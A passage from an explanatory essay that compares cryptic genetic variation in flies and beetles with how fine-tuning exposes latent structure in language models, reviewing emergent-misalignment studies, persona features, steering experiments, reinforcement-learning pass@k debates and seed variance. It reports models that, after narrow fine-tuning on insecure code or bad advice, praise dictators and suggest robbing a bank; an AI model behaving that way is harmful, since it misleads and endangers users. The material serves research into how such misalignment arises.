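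The fifth premise is harder to satisfy in flies than in yeast, because flies reproduce sexually in every generation. Suppose a parent has one copy of an allele that makes Hsp90 run short more easily and, on another chromosome, one copy of the useful variant it exposes. Half of the offspring that inherit the variant will not inherit the allele. Once the variant no longer depends on the shortage, its spread does not make the allele more common. Griswold and Masel doubt that a switch like the yeast prion could evolve in a species that always reproduces sexually, though they modelled only yeast.

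Carey and colleagues suggested that severe stress reduces free Hsp90 in a whole population at once. If so, a mechanism that releases cryptic variation under stress gives no individual an advantage over its neighbours. Selection can favour an allele that promotes this release only if its carriers release more variation than others do.

Flour beetles provide the most suggestive evidence that animals regulate Hsp90 in a way that might release variation. Direct stress usually raises the activity of Hsp90 genes, which makes it hard to tell whether animals ever reduce their Hsp90 when they anticipate danger. In *Downregulation of the evolutionary capacitor Hsp90 is mediated by social cues*, Peuß, Eggert and colleagues (2015) therefore exposed unharmed beetles to a sign of danger rather than danger itself. They kept 24 unharmed beetles in a jar with 24 they had pricked with a needle, while the control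 jars held only unwounded beetles.

After 12 and 18 hours, *Hsp83*, the beetles' main Hsp90 gene, was less active in the unharmed companions of wounded beetles than in the controls. In a second experiment, the researchers separated males from females and tested both virgin and mated beetles, to check that mating did not explain the result. Overall, two Hsp90 genes were consistently less active in the companions. The researchers suggest that beetles might use signs of danger to produce more varied offspring, some of which could do better in bad conditions.

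This fits the switch hypothesis better than an accidental shortage would, because the beetles lowered Hsp90 activity without suffering the stress themselves. But the researchers measured messenger RNA, not the amount of Hsp90 protein, and a brief drop in the RNA may have little effect on the protein. An enzyme that insects use against infection also became more active in the companions, so the drop in *Hsp83* might be part of preparing for infection and unrelated to hidden variation.

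The experiment also did not test whether any variants were released. An adult beetle's body has already formed, so releasing variants would matter mainly in its offspring. Researchers could rear the offspring of beetles kept with wounded companions and the offspring of controls, then compare how many inherited forms appear in each group. To support the switch hypothesis, parents kept with wounded companions would also have to leave more surviving descendants than controls when conditions worsened, and enough more to make up for the malformed offspring produced after false alarms.

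## What fine-tuning brings out of neural networks

A small intervention can also change how an artificial neural network behaves. As with cryptic variation, researchers have to find out whether the intervention created the new behaviour or exposed something already there. Most of this research is on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of 5,120 activations is a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is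 a point on a plane. Some directions in this space correspond to recognizable properties of the text, such as sarcasm.

Researchers can change a network's activations along a direction without changing any weights. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the direction is the first axis. Steering means adding to the activations along that axis, so adding 2 gives (5, 4). Removing the direction sets the first number to zero, which gives (0, 4). Researchers can do the same with several directions at once by treating them as a subspace.

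### Three tests for latent structure

Latent structure is a feature or mechanism already in a network before fine-tuning that has little effect on its ordinary output. To show that fine-tuning brought out such a structure, researchers need evidence of three kinds:

1. Discovery: they can find the structure before fine-tuning.
2. Blocking: the new behaviour does not appear if they disable the structure.
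3. Activation: the behaviour appears without fine-tuning if they turn the structure on.

No single test is enough. A large network represents many things, so a structure found before fine-tuning may be unrelated to the behaviour. Blocking the structure may prevent the behaviour only because it stops the model from learning anything. Activating it may produce the behaviour through a mechanism that fine-tuning does not use. Both interventions also need a control in which researchers block or activate a random direction, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers.

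### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training on bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to programming requests, in which the code had security flaws that the answers did not mention. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes how such models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues counted 20 percent of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

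In a control experiment, presenting the same flawed code as material for a security course removed most of the broad misbehaviour, so the flaws cannot be the whole cause. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model what kinds of people write what kinds of text. Harmful code without an innocent reason suggests a malicious or reckless author, and the model begins to answer other questions as that author would.

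In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after fine-tuning models on bad advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning on incorrect car advice, the model GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. They also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives scores for its own answers instead of examples to copy. Because a score conveys much less information than a written example, they suspected that the model already represented the broad behaviour.

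They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they shortlisted the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. The feature that controlled misalignment most effectively, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly in pretraining text to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

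This is good evidence on activation but weaker evidence on discovery, because the researchers found the feature by examining models they had already fine-tuned. It is also not a full blocking test, because they weakened the feature after fine-tuning, which does not show that the misalignment needed it to develop.

The feature's activity increased when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, but the models' answers showed no misalignment until the share of bad examples reached about 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

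### A persona subspace found in advance

Nadaf's study, published in July 2026, applied all three tests to one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote a response and then processed it twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was identical both times, so any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

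Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas and obtained a subspace of four directions from each. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and 0.0008 is expected by chance. Nadaf fixed the subspace for the later experiments before fine-tuning any model on bad advice.

In these experiments, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that nonsense did not count.

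| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random direction added | None |

The activation result is strong because misalignment rose steadily with the dose while at least 98 percent of the responses stayed coherent. The blocking result is harder to interpret because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice in its training examples. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero, so it is unsurprising that the behaviour did not spread. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The result would be more convincing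 if the model still gave the bad advice it was trained on but behaved well elsewhere.

Timing also mattered, because when Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only about 36 percent of the misalignment disappeared. The finished model may therefore have other ways of producing the behaviour. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing certain weights along the subspace, and the rate of misalignment barely changed (26.6 percent, versus 26.7 percent without the restriction). Apparently, changes to the weights in other directions can still activate the subspace.

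The study also did not reproduce the security-course result. Models that Nadaf trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. At the first step of training, the insecure version pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7 percent harder than the educational version, as expected, but ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. The persona subspace may explain how broad misbehaviour arises in this model, but these results give little support to the idea that the apparent intention behind the code activates it.

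Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been trained as an assistant, so the subspace may date from that stage rather than from pretraining. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides some evidence for an earlier origin. Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. About 2.8 percent of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1 percent when random directions were added instead. The effect is small, but it would be hard to explain if the two models had acquired the direction separately after pretraining.

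### The same data, different outcomes

Whether fine-tuning activates the persona also depends on how it changes the weights. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a 5,120 by 5,120 table of weights, full fine-tuning can adjust about 26 million numbers, while a typical LoRA correction has about 330,000.

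Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using LoRA and full fine-tuning. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time after LoRA but only 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning, which also moved its activations slightly away from the misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA, which adjusts few parameters, takes the shortcut of adopting a bad character, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit alone. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, at a rate of more than 20 percent. The difference between the methods on insecure code may be specific to this family of models, since full fine-tuning on such code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

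Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. This raised misalignment from about 24 to 50 percent, whereas Nadaf had eliminated it by removing a similar structure. The difference may be that training can compensate for steering but not for removal. Suppose the activation along the direction is 3 and steering subtracts 5. Training can compensate by raising the underlying value to 8, which remains when the steering stops. Removal sets the value to zero however large it was, so raising it has no effect. Tests that block a direction can therefore produce opposite results depending on the method.

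*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the activation test on four open models. Of 126 features selected mainly for their descriptions, 25 could produce misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a single feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. The features whose activity rose most during fine-tuning were not the most effective for steering, so a large change in a feature is poor evidence that it causes the behaviour.

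They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the effective features. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation. Fine-tuning on a feature's top documents raised that feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases. But when the researchers tidied up such documents, paired them with suitable questions and fine-tuned three of the models on them, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, and 32 percent of that model's answers were incoherent.

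Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material worked better, producing up to 10.4 percent misaligned answers and less than 10 percent incoherent ones. Similar pairs based on random documents produced 4.0 percent misaligned answers in the same model, so the subject matter contributed to the effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the model's role as an assistant. This would explain why training on text about villains is not enough, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style.

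Fine-tuning may also damage a model's personas, not just select a bad one. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models play 100 characters and answer each question of a moral questionnaire ten times. GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Across four families of models, a measure of how consistently a character repeated its answers fell by 75 percent on average.

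Some of this damage comes from fine-tuning in general. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's extreme answers to 48 percent and lowered the average consistency measure by 60 percent. The models trained on insecure code showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so they had not just become less capable. Costa and Vicente did not test whether the cruder characters cause misaligned answers, but their results make it doubtful that fine-tuning only strengthens an intact persona.

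### Abilities and repeated attempts

An early controlled study suggested that fine-tuning changes a network's abilities less than it seems to. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained small networks, whose workings they could inspect, on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning usually left existing abilities in place and added a thin "wrapper" over them. Even an ability that seemed to have vanished could return after a little more training. Large language models are much harder to inspect, so later researchers have mostly compared which problems a model can solve before and after training.

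The main dispute is about why reinforcement learning greatly improves models at mathematics and programming. A model attempts many problems, an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful responses more likely. The model may learn to solve new problems, or it may more often find solutions it would already have found occasionally.

Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

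1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Training raises its success on A to 60 percent but lowers its success on B to zero.

| Attempts | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 30% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 48% | 50% |
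| 256 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On a harder test, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

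One study concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones. But when a model learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, its pass@k was higher than the base model's at every k. This suggests that pass@k can detect new solutions when training does add them.

Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the problems the base model solved least often. The model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school-level exercises, and for 5 of 6 unambiguous cases from AIME. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because a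 program has to pass a series of tests.

### Which choices does the training change?

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an activation test. It compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. In one experiment, the base model wrote the solution, but the trained model's preferred token replaced the base model's wherever the two differed, which was about 4 percent of the time.

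| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The borrowed tokens supplied about 90 percent of the trained model's advantage on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the combination solved more problems than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Lucky guesses may have helped the base model catch up, since its final answers varied more than the trained model's and the researchers graded only final answers.

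The trained model nearly always began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its success rate from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the full gain. A modest part of the ability therefore passes the activation test. The trained model also often wrote "Wait", usually before checking its work. But making the base model write "Wait" at fixed points cut its success rate to 4.5 percent, so the value of checking evidently depends on doing it at the right moment.

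Four percent of an average response is about 250 tokens. If the base model would make each of these choices half the time, it would make all of them in about one response in 10^75. That calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because most of the borrowed tokens in the solutions the researchers examined were changes of wording, and many different routes can lead to the right answer. Still, a model may be able to take each step of a solution but almost never take them all in one attempt. Whether that ability counts as latent depends on how many attempts one allows. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not show that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could not produce.

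Neither they nor Yue and colleagues blocked any internal structure during training. In a blocking test for reasoning, researchers might disable a model's representation of its own mistakes and then check whether reinforcement learning still improves the model's results.

The limits that Yue and colleagues found may also come from the usual training procedure rather than from reinforcement learning itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if a model never solves a problem, training has no successful attempt to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows eight attempts, the chance of getting a success to learn from is less than one in a thousand. The paper argues that training needs added structure before rewards become informative on such problems, and that a suitable curriculum, or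 planned sequence of tasks, can take a model beyond its original limits.

Testing that claim requires many attempts by the base model. If the model fails a problem on all 256 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to find an occasional success and reinforce it.

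## Is cryptic variation a good model of fine-tuning?

Training a language model on bad car advice can lead it to recommend robbing a bank, much as a dose of geldanamycin can lead a fly to grow a deformed eye. In both cases, a narrow intervention has effects far beyond its apparent target. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a forum post about a different comparison between evolution and AI, argues that an evolutionary example is evidence about AI only if the same mechanism operates in both. By that standard, the resemblance matters only if fine-tuning works the way impairing Hsp90 does.

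Published comparisons address this question only briefly. Ng and Kinjo (2022), in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution*, point out that Andreas Wagner's model of genes as switches is mathematically equivalent to a recurrent neural network, which feeds its output back in as input. But they find no counterpart of cryptic variation in machine learning, because weights that do not improve performance tend to be eliminated. *Fruit of Preterition*, a speculative blog post, compares canalization to a flat minimum, a setting of the weights at which small changes hardly affect the network's error. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative network that tolerates many changes to its parameters, so that variation can build up in a population.

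None of these works spells out the assumptions that the comparison with Hsp90 requires. The four premises below are a new reconstruction of them, and the experiment proposed later is also new.

1. The structure behind the new behaviour existed before the disturbance.
2. Something in the normal system hid its effect.
3. The disturbance carried no information about which behaviour would appear.
4. The structure persisted because selection could not act on it while it was hidden.

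All four premises are plausible for the defects that Rutherford and Lindquist exposed in flies. For language models, the persona results are fair evidence that a relevant structure can exist before fine-tuning, but the other three premises have much weaker support.

### Silent or suppressed?

The persona subspace has little effect on a model's ordinary answers, but this may only be because ordinary questions don't describe the speaker. Nadaf located the subspace by telling the model that the speaker was reckless, which was enough to change the model's activations. The small effect on ordinary answers is therefore not evidence that something suppresses the subspace.

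Training as an assistant might still act as a buffer that holds back bad characters. If the buffer were fragile, almost any further training should weaken it and release some misbehaviour. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice in four subject areas and, for comparison, on the same amount of harmless material spread equally widely. The model gave misaligned answers 26.9 percent of the time after training on the bad advice and 1.0 percent after training on the harmless material. This is only moderate evidence against a fragile buffer, because harmless answers are also examples of good assistance and might strengthen a buffer while other changes weaken it.

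The two cases also differ in how much information the disturbance carries about the outcome. Geldanamycin can produce odd wings in one fly and deformed eyes in another, and the fly's alleles largely determine which defect appears. Fine-tuning data contain examples of the behaviour they encourage. In Betley and colleagues' security-course control, even the apparent purpose of the code changed the outcome, although Nadaf's models did not reproduce that result.

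Nadaf also tried adding text that made bad answers unsurprising, so that they revealed less about the speaker. This weakened the first training step's push towards misaligned answers. A scrambled version of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect, so the meaning of the added text mattered. Nadaf did not test whether the difference lasted until the end of training.

The premise is even harder to defend given how networks learn. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, but training changes each weight in a direction that should reduce the error on the examples. Ng and Kinjo liken this to Lamarckian evolution. In the fly experiments, the desired trait played a role only when the experimenter chose which flies to breed. Fine-tuning disturbs the network and selects for the desired behavior in the same step. It is more like breeding for one trait and finding that another has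 changed too, because the same alleles affect both.

### Did training leave the structure alone?

An allele is cryptic only if the population rarely meets the conditions that bring out its effect. Pretraining text, however, regularly includes villains, swindlers and careless advisers. A model can predict their words better if it represents what kind of person is speaking, so pretraining probably favoured features that represent this. If one document in 1,000 has a malicious speaker, a training set of a trillion tokens includes about a billion tokens from such documents.

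Nadaf looked for a flat direction in the weights behind the persona, meaning one along which changes make little difference, and did not find one. Moving the weights along directions associated with the persona increased a measure of behavioural error about seven times as steeply, in total, as moving them along random directions. One might expect a much smaller effect if nothing had ever tested the persona structure. However, the directions came from the weight changes of models already fine-tuned on bad advice, and Nadaf measured their effect on a model already trained as an assistant. The result therefore shows that the model is sensitive to these weights now, which is only indirect evidence about what pretraining rewarded.

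A more direct test would be to remove the persona subspace from a model not trained as an assistant. If the model then became worse at predicting the speech of malicious characters, but no worse at predicting other text, that would be good evidence that pretraining kept the subspace because it was useful.

### Plasticity as the better comparison

Phenotypic plasticity fits the persona results better than cryptic variation does. Honeybee larvae, for example, become queens or workers depending on their food. Selection has kept both outcomes because colonies regularly need both, so the food that produces a queen is not releasing a hidden defect.

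Ng and Kinjo distinguish between the environment's role in inducing a phenotype and its role in selecting among phenotypes. Text plays both roles in pretraining, since the earlier words indicate who is speaking and the next word determines the model's error. Fine-tuning could then make a response appear without the cue it used to require, much as Waddington's selection made broken crossveins appear without heat. Ng and Kinjo compare retraining a network to genetic accommodation, the broader term biologists use for any adaptive genetic change in how the environment regulates a trait.

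The two explanations make different predictions:

| Question | Cryptic variation | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Did training include the conditions that bring out the behaviour? | Rarely or never | Regularly |
| Can a suitable prompt bring it out before fine-tuning? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Does removing the structure make the network worse at its training task? | Hardly | Yes, where the behaviour is appropriate |
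| How do networks from different training runs respond to the same disturbance? | Differently | Much alike |

Nadaf's study of three models fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports provides some evidence of a common response. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. But all three models came from one pretrained network, so the result doesn't show how separately pretrained networks would respond.

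Plasticity is a weaker explanation for the gains in mathematics. A base model already solves some hard problems occasionally without a special cue, and reinforcement learning makes those successes more common. The threshold model of crossveinless wings fits better, because there too selection made a rare trait common. Cues still play some part, as the experiment with the opening word "Alright" showed.

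### Networks that differ only under new conditions

Geneticists measure cryptic variation among the members of a population, so a single network cannot show it. A better counterpart is a set of networks that behave alike on inputs like those they were trained on but differently on new kinds of input. Researchers can produce such a set by repeating the training with different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

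McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier added to the model. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

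| Test sentences | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Misleading passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the three unfamiliar kinds, so most of the models were relying on the shortcut to some extent. The range for prepositional phrases is 60 times as wide as the range for familiar sentences. Comparing percentages can mislead when averages differ, but the range is still about 48 times as wide on a log-odds scale, which stretches out values near 0 and 100 percent.

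Part of the contrast comes from averaging, because the familiar test mixes many kinds of sentence and each of the other tests contains only one. Two models could therefore have the same overall score on the familiar test but make different mistakes. But pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the familiar sentences, so their differences there were small, though not completely hidden.

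All 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights, apart from the added classifier, so fine-tuning created the hidden variation among them rather than releasing it. The unfamiliar sentences then exposed that variation.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same models. Those that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lay in separate basins, regions of low error with higher error between them. These basins resemble neighbouring valleys in Waddington's landscape, and small accidents early in training could determine which basin a model enters.

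D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why a good test score may not reveal such differences. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data. They contrast this with cases where the training data reward a mistake. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious spots. Retraining it with another seed would probably produce the same fault, whereas networks from an underspecified procedure can have different faults. Nearly every copy of BERT got the misleading passives wrong, which looks more like the shared kind of fault. The errors on swapped subjects and objects look more like the kind that varies between networks.

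D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. Similarly, Frank (2026) argues in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* that different arrangements of gene regulation may produce the same phenotype in every environment encountered so far but different phenotypes in a new one.

### Do larger networks differ less?

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) have since released the networks needed to study this. They added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

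Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared how models trained from different seeds predict the next token. During training, the predictions first became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly converged again, except in smaller models, which never reconverged. Among the models that did, larger ones reconverged faster. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if training corrects differences most where it tests them most often.

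*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also reports that networks from different seeds develop in remarkably similar ways. These findings count against the idea that every training run produces a very different network. But networks that agree on ordinary text can still disagree under new conditions, as the copies of BERT did.

Frank argues that systems with many more adjustable parameters than their task requires should cope better with new environments. If so, large networks might have less hidden variation to expose. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task, and the larger version's results varied more. After correcting for the chance selection of test questions, the estimated standard deviation in error rate was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08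 for the larger. One pair of models is weak evidence about size in general, but it shows that fine-tuning a larger network does not always give more consistent results.

### Divergence without a buffer

Hermisson and Wagner warned that a release of variation does not prove buffering, and their warning applies to networks too. Imagine three networks that each multiply one input by *a*, another by *b*, and add the results. In training, the two inputs are always equal, and the correct output is equal to either of them, so any network with *a* + *b* = 1 fits the training data perfectly.

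| Network | *a* | *b* | Output when the inputs are 2 and 2 | Output when the inputs are 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The networks give the same outputs for familiar inputs and different outputs for new ones, but no part of them suppresses differences. They are also no more robust under familiar conditions than under new ones. Adding 0.1 to *a* raises the output by 0.2 in both conditions, while adding 0.1 to *b* raises it by 0.2 in the familiar condition and has no effect in the new one. The average effect of a new change is therefore smaller under the new conditions, even though the variance between networks has risen from zero.

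The example also weakens Ng and Kinjo's reason for finding no counterpart of cryptic variation. Network B has no useless weight to eliminate, but it still differs from A and C in a way that training cannot detect.

### An experiment to separate buffering from selection

To find out whether networks buffer differences, researchers could train many networks from different seeds and choose a behaviour that varies among them. They would compare the full set with a subset of networks that behave nearly alike. They would apply the same uninformative disturbance to every network, such as deleting a random 5 percent of its connections, and measure the variance in that behaviour within each group before and after.

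Suppose the networks' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the filter keeps the 38 percent that lie within 5 points of the average. Suppose also that scores before and after the disturbance have a correlation of 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the variances should be roughly these:

| | All networks, before | All networks, after | Filtered networks, before | Filtered networks, after |
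|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffering | 100 | 100 | 8 | 77 |
| Disturbance doubles the spread | 100 | 400 | 8 | 308 |

The variance in the filtered group rises nearly tenfold even without buffering, because the disturbance changes the networks' order and brings out differences that the filter did not test. A rise only in the filtered group would therefore favour the selection explanation, while a clear rise in both groups would favour buffering. If the variance rose in the filtered group but fell among all the networks, the result would resemble the experiments on Hsp90 and yeast cell shape.

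Training is also a filter, so even the unfiltered group may look buffered in any behaviour that training rewarded. The researchers should choose a behaviour that training did little to constrain. They should also add a group modelled on the mutation-accumulation lines by copying one trained network many times and making small random changes to each copy's weights. They should keep every copy that still works at all, however it behaves. If these copies also differed more from one another after the disturbance, the case for buffering would be much stronger.

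The disturbance has to actually be uninformative, and fine-tuning on scrambled examples might not qualify. When Nadaf kept the tokens of the insecure code but destroyed their link to the requests, the first training step pointed towards misaligned answers more strongly than with the intact examples. Deleting network connections at random avoids this problem, but the deletions differ between networks and add variance, so each network needs several random deletions. If one network's scores have a variance of 40 across 20 deletions, chance adds about 2 to the variance among the networks' averages, and researchers should subtract it.

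The filter and the later measurements should use different questions, or networks that were just lucky will look alike. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, the best 15 percent of the smaller BERT models on one set of questions scored only 0.09 percentage points above average on another. The researchers should also check that the result holds on a log-odds scale, since a disturbance that moves scores away from 0 or 100 percent can increase their variance without removing any buffer.

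The ten networks of each size from van der Wal and colleagues would be enough for a trial run, but not for a firm answer. With ten networks, the standard error of an estimated variance is about 47 percent of the true variance, and only about four of the ten would pass the filter. With 100 networks, the standard error is about 14 percent, or 23 percent for the 38 that pass the filter. McCoy and colleagues have published the weights of all 100 of their models, so a first test on those would take little compute, though it would cover only differences that arise in fine-tuning.

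Researchers could also use the same networks to test whether fine-tuning is more like plasticity. They would train the small networks enough to answer questions coherently, then fine-tune every network on the same bad advice. If all the networks moved towards the same kind of misbehaviour, so that the average changed a lot but the spread changed little, they would be responding plastically, like bee larvae given the same food. If some became malicious, others became careless and others hardly changed, and repeating the fine-tuning showed that these differences depended on the pretraining seed, cryptic variation would be the better model.
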